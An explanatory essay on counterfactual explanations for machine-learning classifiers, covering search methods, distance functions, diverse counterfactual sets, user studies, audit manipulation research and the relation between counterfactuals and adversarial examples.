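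A second search for the same applicant, starting at £8,000 with a large enough λ, would find the £7,000 counterfactual. Because the result can depend on the starting point, Wachter and colleagues search from several random points and keep the best one. However, no fixed number of restarts guarantees finding the nearest counterfactual, and with dozens of features there are many more places to search. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, object that such a search can give the same person different explanations on different runs. Different explanations are useful to someone who wants alternatives, but they are hard to defend if she asks the same question twice and the company presents each answer as the smallest change.

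The search can also stall if it uses a probability that is nearly flat. Many classifiers convert a score like the lender's into a probability, with a score of 0 corresponding to 50%. At a score of −7, the probability is about 0.1% and its slope is about 270 times smaller than at the decision boundary, so the search barely moves. Pawelczyk and colleagues avoid this by using the score before it is converted.

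A more recent survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), finds that gradient searches in general can "spectacularly overshoot" the necessary change and sometimes return no counterfactual even when one exists.

### Models without a gradient

Gradient descent does not work on a decision tree, which classifies a case by applying a series of tests to its features. Suppose a tree approves anyone with an income of at least £40,000 or savings of at least £10,000. For the applicant with an income of £30,000 and savings of £4,000, a slight increase in either does not change the tree's output. The gradient is therefore zero and gives the search no direction to follow. This is a serious limitation because lenders and other organisations often use tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees, for data in tables.

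One solution is to smooth the tree. Parmentier and Vidal describe a method by Lucic and colleagues that replaces each yes-or-no split with a gradual transition, so that gradient descent works. An older method, feature tweaking, finds the paths in each tree that lead to the wanted class and changes the features to fit one of them. A change that gives the wanted class in one tree may not change the prediction of the whole ensemble, and feature tweaking does not always find a valid counterfactual.

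Other methods only submit inputs to the model and observe its decisions. A simple one samples random inputs at increasing distances from the original until one receives the desired decision. Genetic algorithms keep the best candidates from each round and combine or alter them to produce the next. Unlike gradient search, these methods work on any model, and an outside auditor can use them without access to its internals. But they don't prove that the result is the nearest counterfactual.

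Exact methods offer that proof, but they need access to the whole model. For the small tree above, the calculation is easy. The nearest approved point with a higher income is £10,000 away and the nearest with higher savings is £6,000 away, so the counterfactual is the second point, where savings are £10,000. An ensemble of hundreds of trees divides the inputs into far too many regions to check one by one. Parmentier and Vidal write the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each level of each tree, a 0-or-1 variable records whether the counterfactual goes left or right. Further constraints ensure that a single set of feature values fits all these choices and that the ensemble gives the wanted class. The solver repeatedly splits the possibilities into groups and discards a group when it can show that nothing in it is better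 than the best counterfactual found so far.

With this method, Parmentier and Vidal found optimal counterfactuals within seconds for data sets with more than fifty features and ensembles of hundreds of trees. An earlier exact method, MACE, uses a logic solver to check whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance, then narrows the distance down. Its published tests had covered three data sets with at most 14 features.

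Exact search methods for tree ensembles have continued to improve. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) introduced one based on constraint programming, which rules out combinations of feature values that cannot satisfy all the conditions, and compared it with integer programming and logic solvers on ten data sets. According to the 2026 survey, constraint programming appears the most versatile, but a logic-based method does best when each tree casts a single vote. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) does most of the computation in advance. It rewrites the ensemble as one large tree, which divides the inputs into boxes, and indexes them. When a person asks for an explanation, the program looks up the nearest box with the wanted decision, which takes milliseconds according to the survey.

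Integer programs can also find the nearest counterfactuals for some neural networks. But Karimi and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard for both networks and tree ensembles, so no known method solves every case quickly as models grow. Most methods for large networks therefore still use gradients.

### Models trained to mislead the search

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest company could exploit local minima. In their scenario, an auditor checks a model for discrimination by comparing how far two groups are, on average, from their counterfactuals. The company wants to pass this audit while secretly offering one group much easier changes.

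To do this, the company trains the network together with a small fixed change to the input data, called a shift. Both groups get counterfactuals at similar distances if the auditor runs the search on people's real data, but if the company first adds the shift to the favoured group's data, the search finds much closer counterfactuals for that group. In the paper's illustration, the shift changes a man's age by half a year.

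Slack and colleagues trained the network in two stages. They first looked for a small shift and a set of weights that kept the network accurate and gave refused members of the favoured group a favourable score once the shift was added. They then kept the shift fixed and adjusted the weights further, so that the two groups' distances matched without the shift and the favoured group's distance fell with it. This second stage requires knowing how the end point of a search moves when the weights change. They calculated this without tracing every step of the search, by using the fact that the gradient of the objective is zero where the search converges.

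They tested networks with four layers of 200 units on two data sets. Communities and Crime has 99 numerical features of American communities and asks whether a community has violent crime; the disadvantaged group was communities with a black majority. German Credit concerns loan applicants, with women as the disadvantaged group, and the search could change seven features. Slack and colleagues attacked the original method, a variant that favours changing few features, a method called Prototypes that draws the counterfactual towards a real case with the favourable outcome, and DiCE. These were the average distances for Communities and Crime:

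| Search method | Disadvantaged group | Favoured group | Favoured group with shift | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times |
| Sparse variant | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times |
| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times |

On German Credit the reductions were between 1.8 and 2.2 times, probably because there were fewer features to manipulate. Accuracy fell only slightly. The network with the twentyfold reduction classified 80.9% of test cases correctly, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary network, although the one built against the sparse variant fell to 77.9%.

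Slack and colleagues measured all these distances from people's real data, including those in the column with the shift. So a counterfactual about 1.76 away existed for the average member of the favoured group, but the auditor's search returned one about twenty times as far away. The shift gave no such advantage in an ordinary network, where the original method found counterfactuals for the favoured group at an average distance of 19.11 without the shift and 21.39 with it.

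The twentyfold figure depends on where the search starts. Slack and colleagues started at the person's own data, as many programs do, whereas Wachter and colleagues had recommended several random starts. When Slack and colleagues trained a manipulated network against a search with a random start, the reduction was only 4.3-fold. It fell to 1.2-fold when the search started from the person's data plus random noise, and the manipulated network's accuracy dropped to 75.3%. An honestly trained model would not lose accuracy this way, because the choice of starting point does not affect it. Letting the search change fewer features also made the manipulation less effective, as did using a network with a quarter of the parameters. But the smaller network's accuracy fell from 80% to 72%, and an honest company that used one would lose accuracy too.

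The attack also requires the company to know which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic, since regulators often publish their tests.

Later researchers have tried to make counterfactuals less sensitive to small changes in the input. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) proposed measuring this sensitivity by the average distance between a person's counterfactual and the counterfactuals for slightly altered copies of her data. Jiang and colleagues report that, by this measure, counterfactuals that resemble real cases are more stable than those chosen only for being closest to the input. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) looks for sets of counterfactuals that stay similar when the input contains noise or the company retrains the model on similar data.

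Exact search, where it is feasible, would defeat this manipulation. Shifting a person's data by a small distance cannot change the distance to her nearest counterfactual by more than that, so a company could not use a small shift to hide a much closer counterfactual. But the content of the explanation could still change abruptly. In the example with the dip, the nearest approved loan is £7,000 for someone who asks for £10,900 and £15,000 for someone who asks for £11,100, although both are £3,900 away from approval. Jiang and colleagues cite a proof by Leofante and Potyka that methods that return a single counterfactual cannot in general avoid such jumps. Leofante and Potyka therefore recommend returning a varied set, so that both applicants would hear about both loans.

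## Choosing the distance and handling the features

For the applicant with an income of £30,000 and savings of £4,000, the gradient search found a counterfactual with an income of £30,800 and savings of £7,300, so her explanation would focus mainly on savings. This result depends on the distance function as much as on the lender's model. The search used squared Euclidean distance, and another distance function would give her a different explanation of the same refusal.

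### Median absolute deviation

Wachter and colleagues recommended measuring each change relative to how much the feature varies from person to person. They measured this variation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median gap between people's values and the median value. If five applicants earn £22,000, £28,000, £30,000, £38,000 and £95,000, the median income is £30,000. The gaps from it are £8,000, £2,000, zero, £8,000 and £65,000, so the MAD is £8,000.

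The distance divides the size of each change by the MAD of that feature and adds up the results:

d(x, x') = Σₖ |xₖ − x'ₖ| / MADₖ

An £8,000 change in income therefore counts as 1. One extreme value hardly affects this scale. If a clerk typed the highest income as £950,000, the MAD would still be £8,000. The standard deviation, the more usual measure of spread, would rise from about £27,000 to about £368,000, and almost any change in income would then count as very small.

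Suppose savings have a MAD of £1,000. The applicant needs 0.7 more points to get the loan. She could gain them with £14,000 more income, at a distance of 14/8 = 1.75, or with £3,500 more savings, at a distance of 3.5. Any mixture of the two lies between these distances, so the nearest counterfactual changes only her income, to £44,000. Four distances give four different answers:

| Distance | Income | Savings |
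|---|---|---|
| Squared changes | £30,800 | £7,300 |
| Squared changes, after dividing by the MAD | £41,200 | £4,700 |
| Absolute changes | £30,000 | £7,500 |
| Absolute changes, divided by the MAD (2017) | £44,000 | £4,000 |

Dividing by the MAD moves the change from savings to income, because incomes vary more. Using absolute changes instead of squares concentrates it on one feature. With squares, the first small change in a feature adds almost nothing to the distance and later ones add more and more, so the search changes every feature a little. With absolute changes, each extra pound adds the same distance as the first, so the search puts the whole change into the feature that raises the score most per unit of distance. With a neural network, several features may still change, but usually only a few do.

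The MAD measures how much a feature varies among other people, not how hard it is for the applicant to change. She may find it far easier to save £3,500 than to earn £14,000 more, but the counterfactual changes her income because other applicants' incomes vary widely. If their savings had a MAD above £2,000, it would change her savings instead. Wachter and colleagues called their distance a sensible first choice that users should refine for the task. It is better suited to finding errors in a file than to giving advice because, as they point out, adding absolute changes amounts to treating errors as independent and allowing for an occasional large one.

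### Law students with impossible grades

To show how much the distance matters, Wachter and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units to predict law students' first-year grade average from their earlier grade average, their score on the law-school entrance exam (LSAT), and their race, coded 0 for white and 1 for black. Fairness researchers often use these data because models trained on them are biased against black students. A predicted score of 0 meant an average student, and Wachter and colleagues searched for changes that would bring each of five students to that score. The network predicted above-average grades for the first two, so their counterfactuals describe changes that would lower their predicted scores.

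The table gives each student's grade average, exam score and race, in that order. Race appears as a word where it is exactly 0 or 1:

| Original data | Squared distance | Squared distance, race fixed at 0 or 1 | MAD distance, race fixed at 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 39.0, white | 3.0, 39.0, 0.3 | 1.5, 38.4, white | 3.1, 34.0, white |
| 3.7, 48.0, white | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | −1.6, 45.9, white | 3.7, 32.4, white |
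| 3.3, 28.0, black | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
| 2.4, 28.5, black | 2.6, 28.6, −0.4 | 4.8, 29.4, white | 2.4, 35.8, white |
| 2.7, 18.3, white | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 | 8.4, 20.6, white | 2.7, 34.9, white |

In the first search, race took meaningless values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Limiting it to between 0 and 1 would have removed the negative values but not the fractions. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search twice for each student, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the nearer result. American grade averages normally run from 0 to 4, but in these results the second student's fell to −1.6 and the fifth's rose to 8.4. The squared distance treated a change of one grade point as equal to a change of one exam point, although a grade point is a much larger share of its scale.

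Wachter and colleagues fixed this by scaling the changes. When they divided each squared change by the feature's standard deviation, no grade average moved by more than 0.2, and the exam scores ended between 33.1 and 35.7. With the MAD distance, the grade averages did not change at all. The first student's explanation was then just that the prediction would have been average with an exam score of 34.0.

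The paper that introduced counterfactual explanations included some that described people who could not exist. Its fixes made each feature value possible by itself, but separate tests are needed to check whether all the values could occur together in one person.

Once race was fixed at 0 or 1, it changed only for the two black students, and always to white. In the unrestricted search, however, the race of the second student, who is white, had moved almost all the way to black. That counterfactual was only 0.86 away by the squared distance, and one with race at exactly 1 (black) and a slightly higher grade average should have been little more than 1 away. The published counterfactual has a grade average of −1.6 and is about 32 away. The run with race fixed at 1 therefore probably missed a much nearer counterfactual that would have changed a white student's race.

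### Categories and missing values

The MAD does not work for a feature with only two values, because at least half the people share the median value and the MAD is therefore always zero. Russell (2019) pointed this out in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* and used a multiple of the standard deviation for such features instead. The same problem affects any feature for which most people have the same value, such as the number of missed payments if most applicants have none.

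His replacement still heavily penalizes changes to rare values. About 6% of the law students were black, so the standard deviation of race is about 0.24, and a change from white to black is more than four standard deviations. Russell says this kind of penalty is why the 2017 counterfactuals did not change white students' race. He adds that with a slightly less biased model, the search might never have changed anyone's race.

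Features with more than two categories cause another problem. Programmers usually split a feature such as housing into several columns, one for each category, such as "owns" or "rents", with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. A search that treats these columns as ordinary numbers can return a counterfactual in which someone half owns and half rents, or does both.

Credit files also mix numbers with codes. Russell used data on home-equity credit from the scoring company FICO, in which "months since most recent delinquency" can be a number of months or a code. For example, −7 can mean that the person has never been delinquent, and −9 means that there is no credit-bureau record. The difference between two codes is therefore not a meaningful distance. Russell split each such feature into a number and a set of yes-or-no columns, and required exactly one option to apply. He then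 found the nearest counterfactual by integer programming, which he could use because his classifier was linear. The 2017 paper had handled race by fixing its value in separate runs, but doing that for every combination of codes here would have taken about four million runs.

According to one of the resulting explanations, an applicant would have got a good rating if her external risk estimate had been 72 instead of −9, the code for a missing value. Her only problem was the missing entry, which she could ask someone to supply.

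DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, uses a simpler rule. Any change of category counts as 1, and no change counts as 0. They chose this rule because how common a category is is a poor guide to how hard it is to enter. A degree, for example, is hard to get however many people have one. But the rule also treats getting a degree and changing a loan's purpose as equally large changes, so they let users set their own weights.

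### Range limits and the diabetes example

Wachter and colleagues also trained a similar network on medical data about women of Pima heritage. It scored each woman's risk of diabetes from 0 to 1, using eight features that included age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They asked what would have to be different for her score to be 0.5. They used the MAD distance and kept every feature within the range found in the training data, a limit meant to prevent results such as a grade average of 8.4.

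According to the explanations, the first woman would score 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level were 154.3, and the second would if hers were 169.5. The third would score 0.51 if her plasma glucose concentration were 158.3 and her insulin level were 160.5.

A patient could do little with such a sentence. It leaves out her present insulin level and score, so she cannot tell whether the level should rise or fall, or whether her score would improve. She cannot set her insulin level directly, and whatever she did to change it would probably also affect her glucose or weight, which the sentence holds constant. The target score of 0.51 is not a healthy result either, and would still count as high risk if a clinic used that label for scores above 0.5.

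Wachter and colleagues compare these sentences to a doctor's warning that a body mass index above 40 means a greater risk of ill health, and add that a counterfactual can be more personal because it takes the patient's other features into account. But unlike the insulin sentence, the doctor's warning gives a direction and a general risk. The insulin sentence would be more useful to a doctor who suspected a laboratory error, because it identifies one measurement that could change the result by itself.

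Range limits also apply to each feature separately, so they would allow a 21-year-old with twelve pregnancies if the data included a 21-year-old and an older woman with twelve pregnancies. Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, make this objection to DiCE, which lets users set a range for each feature but not a relation between features.

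### One counterfactual or several

A company that sends only one counterfactual has to decide which qualities matter most. The nearest counterfactual may make small changes to many features, while one that changes a single feature may be further away. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, note that designers either weigh such qualities against one another or rank them, and rarely justify their choice. Designers also seldom know what a particular recipient needs. Laugel and colleagues therefore favour giving each recipient several diverse counterfactuals.

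Random restarts can produce such a set for a neural network, but Russell points out that for a linear model they all end at the same counterfactual. His method forbids the change used in the last counterfactual and searches again. For the loan applicant, it would first find an income of £44,000 and then, with income fixed, savings of £7,500.

Russell applied this to the same five law students, with a linear model in place of the network. The second student, who was white and had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, got two explanations. The prediction would have been below average if the exam score had been 32.3, or if the student had been black. Changing race alone would also have put the first student's prediction below average. White students could now see the bias, which single counterfactuals had shown only to black students. The change of model may be part of the reason,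 as well as the extra searches, but the single nearest counterfactual for each of these two students again changed only the exam score.

The later explanations in such a list can be useless. For one applicant in the FICO data, the last explanation listed 13 changes, including having opened their oldest account 803 months ago (67 years) instead of 88 (seven years). Russell included the full lists for completeness but advised companies to shorten them.

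### How DiCE rewards variety

DiCE searches for all the counterfactuals together. For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ, it minimises

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term is the average penalty for not receiving the wanted prediction y. It falls to zero once a counterfactual is safely past the threshold, so the search has no reason to push incomes to extreme values. The second term is the average distance from the original input. The third rewards variety through a table of similarities, K, whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is

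Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

Two identical counterfactuals have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart. The determinant, det(K), reduces the table of pairwise similarities, K, to one number. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, that number is 1 − s².

Suppose two suggestions for the loan applicant are incomes of £44,000 and £45,000. DiCE averages the scaled changes over the features, so the two suggestions are only 0.06 apart. Their similarity is 0.94 and the determinant is 0.11. If the second suggestion is instead savings of £7,500, the distance is 2.6, the similarity is 0.28 and the determinant is 0.92, so this pair gets a much larger reward. In a larger set, the determinant is zero if any two counterfactuals are identical.

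The number of changed features has no useful gradient, so DiCE reduces it after generating the counterfactuals. It restores numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, one at a time, as long as the counterfactual keeps its predicted class.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four data sets about income, loans, credit risk and bail. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they requested ten per input. When they used random restarts instead on the bail data, most of the ten were duplicates or invalid. Because DiCE favours variety, its counterfactuals were further from the original input than those of methods without the third term.

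Variety alone does not make the suggestions useful. One case in the income data was a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education and a service job. DiCE's four ways for her to earn more than $50,000 were:

- to be a married man of 65 with a master's degree
- to be 34 and self-employed with a doctorate
- to be 47 and married, with a white-collar job and a 33-hour week
- to be married, finish professional school and work 57 hours a week

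Mothilal and colleagues say that some counterfactuals include getting married because married people in the data tend to earn more. They expect users or experts to specify which features DiCE should leave fixed.

Bobek and colleagues found a similar tension when they generated three counterfactuals per case with each method across 140 data sets. DiCE and repeated runs of the 2017 method gave some of the most varied counterfactuals, but the 2017 method did badly on plausibility, measured by how well a counterfactual fitted relations between features learned from the data. Their own method, DANCE, led on that measure, which is unsurprising because it is designed to respect those relations.

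### What a set costs the reader

Mothilal and colleagues did not determine how many counterfactuals a person can use before choosing among them becomes a burden. To stand in for a reader, they trained a simple classifier on each set of counterfactuals, which assigned a new case to the class of the nearest example. It improved quickly as the set grew, and they suggest that two counterfactuals may be enough to give a reasonable idea of the model's behaviour nearby. People may need more examples than this classifier did, or may be confused by a set size that still improves its performance.

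In a doctoral thesis, Bove (2023) tested a much larger set of counterfactuals on people with little knowledge of AI or finance. The 109 participants whose answers she analysed read about a fictional freelance designer whose loan application had failed. Some saw one counterfactual and others saw 23 from DiCE. On average, those who saw one answered 4.16 of seven questions about the explanation correctly, while those who saw 23 answered 5.14. But 17 of the people who saw 23 complained that the explanations were complex, compared with nine of those who saw one.

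Eight of those who saw the plain list of 23 also thought that changes from different examples belonged together. One proposed borrowing less, finding a new job and waiting ten years, three changes that came from separate counterfactuals. With the simple lender, such a mistake would only waste effort, because more income and more savings both raise the score, but two changes that each work alone might fail when combined if the classifier is a neural network.

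A third group saw the 23 examples with buttons for sorting and filtering them. Ten people in this group picked out the most feasible examples, compared with four in the group with the plain list, but the third group's understanding was no better and just as many complained of complexity. Some complaints may have been about the examples themselves, since Bove concedes that DiCE suited her model poorly and produced some unrealistic suggestions. She also did not test a set of two or three examples, which a lender would be more likely to send.

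A company can also state a range instead of a single value, which gives more information without making the list longer. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared the two in an experiment with 252 people, using mock loan decisions. People who saw ranges understood the system better and were more confident in their answers.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. Its 236 participants estimated house prices with an AI's help. Those who saw ranges did significantly better than those who saw no explanation, while those who saw single values did not. But the difference between ranges and single values was not significant, and neither helped people predict the AI's estimates. For the loan applicant, "at least £44,000" is more informative than "£44,000", but it still does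 not show her that another £3,500 in savings would have been enough.

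## When the change only fools the model

The loan applicant with an income of £30,000 and savings of £4,000 could aim for the nearest approved case. The same search can start from a photograph of a dog and look for the nearest picture that a classifier labels "cat". It will usually return a picture that looks identical to the original. This is an adversarial example, since the label has changed even though the picture still shows a dog. Both searches minimise the distance to an input with a different output, so the objective alone does not explain why the first result is useful and the second only fools the classifier.

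### Ten thousand small changes

Much of the difference comes from the number of features. Suppose the photograph has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each brightness by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, adds up the results and a constant, and labels the photograph "cat" if the total is 0 or more. The dog's photograph scores −5, so the search has to find a change that raises the score by at least 5.

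With squared distance, each pixel changes by the gap times its weight, divided by the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 10,000 × 0.0025 = 25, so each pixel changes by 5 × 0.05 / 25 = 0.01 of the scale. Pixels with a positive weight become lighter and the others become darker. On a screen with 256 levels of grey, this is less than three levels, which nobody would notice. Each pixel's change adds 0.0005 to the score, so the 10,000 changes together add 5.

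With the same weights and gap, each feature has to change by 100 divided by the number of features. For a million pixels, that is 0.0001. With 100 features, each would have to cross its whole scale, and with two, no permitted change would be enough. A loan form has few features, so unless the applicant is already close to approval, at least one has to change by an amount she can see.

Random noise of the same size would hardly affect the classifier. If a poor camera made each pixel lighter or darker by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically change by about 0.05, a hundredth of the change the search produces. A classifier can therefore be reliable on ordinary photographs, even grainy ones, and still fail when a search sets the direction of every pixel's change.

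Real image classifiers are not simple weighted sums, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2015 that many neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in this way. Freiesleben reports that Tanay and Griffin disagreed and showed that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples. The calculation shows how invisible changes can add up to a different label, but other mechanisms may contribute in a real network.

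### What the 2017 paper said about adversarial examples

Wachter and colleagues knew that their method resembled an attack. They discussed DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, and called the result "a counterfactual by a different name". They saw the resemblance as an advantage because attackers had already developed efficient searches for very large networks, and the same techniques could find counterfactuals.

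They gave two reasons why adversarial images do not work as explanations. First, the standard attacks used unsuitable distance functions, most of which favour small changes to many variables over larger changes to a few. Second, the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to be a possible world as to be close to the original. They also warned that researchers would need a better way to characterise real images before relying on counterfactuals for image data. Their own demonstrations used at most eight features.

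The distance they recommended, which adds up absolute changes, would not solve the problem in the 10,000-pixel example. Changing every pixel by 0.01 gives a total change of 100. Turning 100 suitable pixels from black to white, or from white to black, also gives a total of 100 and closes the same gap. If brightness varies equally at every pixel, dividing by the median absolute deviation doesn't alter the comparison. The two changes are therefore equally large by this distance, although one is invisible and the other is a scattering of specks, and neither makes the dog look like a cat. If some weights were slightly larger than the rest, the search would return the specks, which people can see but not interpret.

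### Attacks that give the same advice

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared counterfactual methods with attacks on the kind of data that lenders and courts use. They paired the 2017 gradient method with two well-known attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. DeepFool calculates how far the input would have to move along the gradient to reach the decision boundary if the score were linear. It moves the input that far, computes a new gradient and repeats the step until the label changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises

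c · ℓ(x') + d(x, x')

where ℓ is a penalty that disappears once x' has the wanted label, c sets the weight of this penalty, and every feature must stay between 0 and 1. Apart from this limit, the main difference from the 2017 objective is the penalty, which replaces the squared gap to a target score.

If the score is linear and we ignore the limits on the features, all three methods move the input in the same direction and can differ only in how far they go. Here w is the list of weights, m is the gap to the target, and λ multiplies the distance, as in several later versions of the 2017 method:

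| Method | Change to the input |
|---|---|
| 2017 gradient method | m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²) |
| Carlini–Wagner | c·w |
| DeepFool | m·w / ‖w‖² |

If the target is the decision boundary, the 2017 method approaches DeepFool's answer as λ, the weight of the distance penalty, shrinks to zero. The Carlini–Wagner attack gives the same answer if c equals m / ‖w‖², which is about 16.5 for the loan applicant (m = 0.7, ‖w‖² = 0.0425). All three methods then give her the same advice, an income of £30,800 and savings of £7,300, although DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack were designed to fool classifiers.

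In their 2021 preprint, Pawelczyk and colleagues said instead that the methods coincide at a finite value, λ = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1). This contradicts their formula for the change, under which the change reaches the target only in the limit. The error came from a missing factor of 1/λ in the appendix. For the loan model, the mistaken condition would put the best λ at about −0.04, which would reward the search for moving further away. The version published in 2022 corrects the algebra and states the equivalence as a limit.

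A neural network's score is not linear, but it is often nearly linear over a short distance. Pawelczyk and colleagues used this approximation to derive upper bounds on the distance between a counterfactual and the corresponding adversarial example. For a score that is exactly linear, the distance between the results of the 2017 method and the Carlini–Wagner attack is

|m / (λ + ‖w‖²) − c| · ‖w‖

The bounds are lower for people whose scores are already close to the target, and looser where the gradient is large. None of the pairs in the experiments violated them.

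The third comparison was between two methods that search only among realistic inputs: C-CHVAE, which finds counterfactuals, and the natural adversarial example attack (NAE), which finds adversarial examples. Both use a generative model, a network that turns a short code into a realistic input, and look for a small change to the code that changes the classifier's decision. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that the two methods have the same objective if they share a generative model and no feature has to stay fixed. The methods can still give different results because they sample codes differently.

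For the experiments, they used three data sets:

- Adult, with 48,842 people, where the classifier predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year
- COMPAS, with 10,000 criminal defendants, where it predicts whether to release someone on bail
- German Credit, with 1,000 credit applications, where it predicts whether someone qualifies for credit

They trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a small neural network on each, and changed unfavourable predictions into favourable ones. For every person, they ranked the features by how much each method had changed them and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that two methods ranked the features identically, and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated. These are the lowest and highest averages across the six classifiers:

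| Counterfactual method | Attack | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 gradient method | Carlini–Wagner | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| 2017 gradient method | DeepFool | 0.91 to 0.97 |
| 2017 gradient method | NAE | 0.44 to 0.83 |
| C-CHVAE | Carlini–Wagner | 0.52 to 0.86 |
| C-CHVAE | DeepFool | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| C-CHVAE | NAE | 0.90 to 1.00 |

Correlations between two methods from the same family (two gradient methods or two methods with a generative model) were between 0.90 and 1.00, except for a single 0.88. Correlations across families were lower. How a method searches therefore affected the result more than whether it was designed to explain the classifier or attack it.

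However, the set-up made the methods more likely to agree, because they all used Euclidean distance and could change every feature, and C-CHVAE and NAE shared a generative model. The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended would have made the methods' results differ more. For the loan applicant, it gives an income of £44,000 and unchanged savings, whereas DeepFool changes both.

The correlations also do not show that any of the counterfactuals were misleading. Nobody can check whether an altered person in the Adult data would have earned more than $50,000. Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking whether decision makers who issue counterfactuals are tricking their own models. To answer that, we first need to know what makes a change a trick. We cannot answer it from similar numbers, because DeepFool's advice in the loan example is identical to the 2017 method's and therefore no worse.

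### The meaning of the features

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) accept that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and ask why a counterfactual seems to explain a decision while an adversarial example makes it more puzzling. They reject both reasons Wachter and colleagues gave.

They cite attacks by Su and colleagues that changed a single pixel as evidence against the argument about distance. In most cases, this was enough to make a network assign the image to at least one wrong class. The change is as sparse as possible, and people can see it, but it explains nothing. The attacks also show that the linear example doesn't fully model real networks, because a single pixel in that example could shift the score by at most 0.05.

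Browne and Swift answer the argument about possible worlds by pointing out that researchers have printed adversarial images, photographed them with low-quality cameras and found that the photos still fooled classifiers. People see edited and artificial images all the time, and an attacker could place an adversarial one where a classifier will process it. Browne and Swift grant that such specific noise would be unlikely to occur by chance.

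This answers the claim that adversarial images are impossible better than the claim that they are unrealistic. A printed adversarial image exists because someone calculated it to fool a classifier. Someone who wants to know why a classifier misread an ordinary photograph is asking about ordinary photographs, so it matters how likely the alternative image is.

Browne and Swift attribute the difference to what the features mean. Income, grade average and body mass index are concepts that people already use, so a change in one of them makes sense to the recipient, even when the feature should not have counted. If changing an applicant's race would have changed a hiring decision, the explanation gives her a reason to reject the decision. The redness of one pixel has no such meaning. A picture shows a building because of patterns across many pixels, and these patterns vary from picture to picture,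 so no list of pixel changes will describe them.

They conclude that counterfactuals for images need to refer to something more meaningful than pixels, perhaps the values a network computes in its inner layers. In their invented example, a network labels an image "building" because its hidden neuron 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, has a value of 0.32. The network would have answered "car" if the value had been 0.87. In 2020, however, few neurons had such a clear meaning. Olah and colleagues had found one that responded to various sports balls, but another responded to cats, foxes and cars.

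Later work has tried to supply the meaning in advance. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds a classifier into an image generator, with a layer in which each value stands for a human-defined concept. A user can switch a concept on or off, and the generator changes the relevant parts of the picture. This produces the kind of counterfactual that Browne and Swift wanted, but somebody has to choose the concepts before training, and the method does not reveal what the neurons in an existing network mean.

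Freiesleben objects that meaningful features do not prevent attacks. In his example, a bank asks loan applicants about their age, salary, capital, open loans and number of pets. An applicant gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has. Everyone understands what a pet is, and the change is small and easy to describe, but it tricks the model. Researchers have also developed attacks for tables of data, in which they ask experts which features are irrelevant to a decision and then change those features. If meaningful features were all that separated explanations from attacks, any successful attack on such data would count as an explanation.

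Some counterexamples involve images. Freiesleben describes a postal service that uses a classifier to read handwritten digits and pays the sender €5 for every misdelivered item. One search finds that a stroke at the lower left distinguishes a 6 from a 5, so the engineers learn that the classifier relies on a sensible part of the digit. Another adds dots around a 0 so that the classifier reads it as a 5, which an attacker could use to collect the €5. Both searches change pixels that have no meaning individually, but only the first changes the digit in a way that a person would recognise.

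### The true class of the altered input

Freiesleben himself argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or not. He supports this with an imaginary classifier that never makes a mistake. A search that starts from a handwritten 3 can still find the nearest image that the classifier classifies as a 9. That image really is a 9, and its difference from the 3 shows what separates the digits. This classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two cannot be the same thing.

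He also argues that a counterfactual must be the input nearest the original that gets a different output, while an adversarial example only has to lie within some chosen distance of the original. Adversarial examples further from the decision boundary often work better and are more likely to fool other models.

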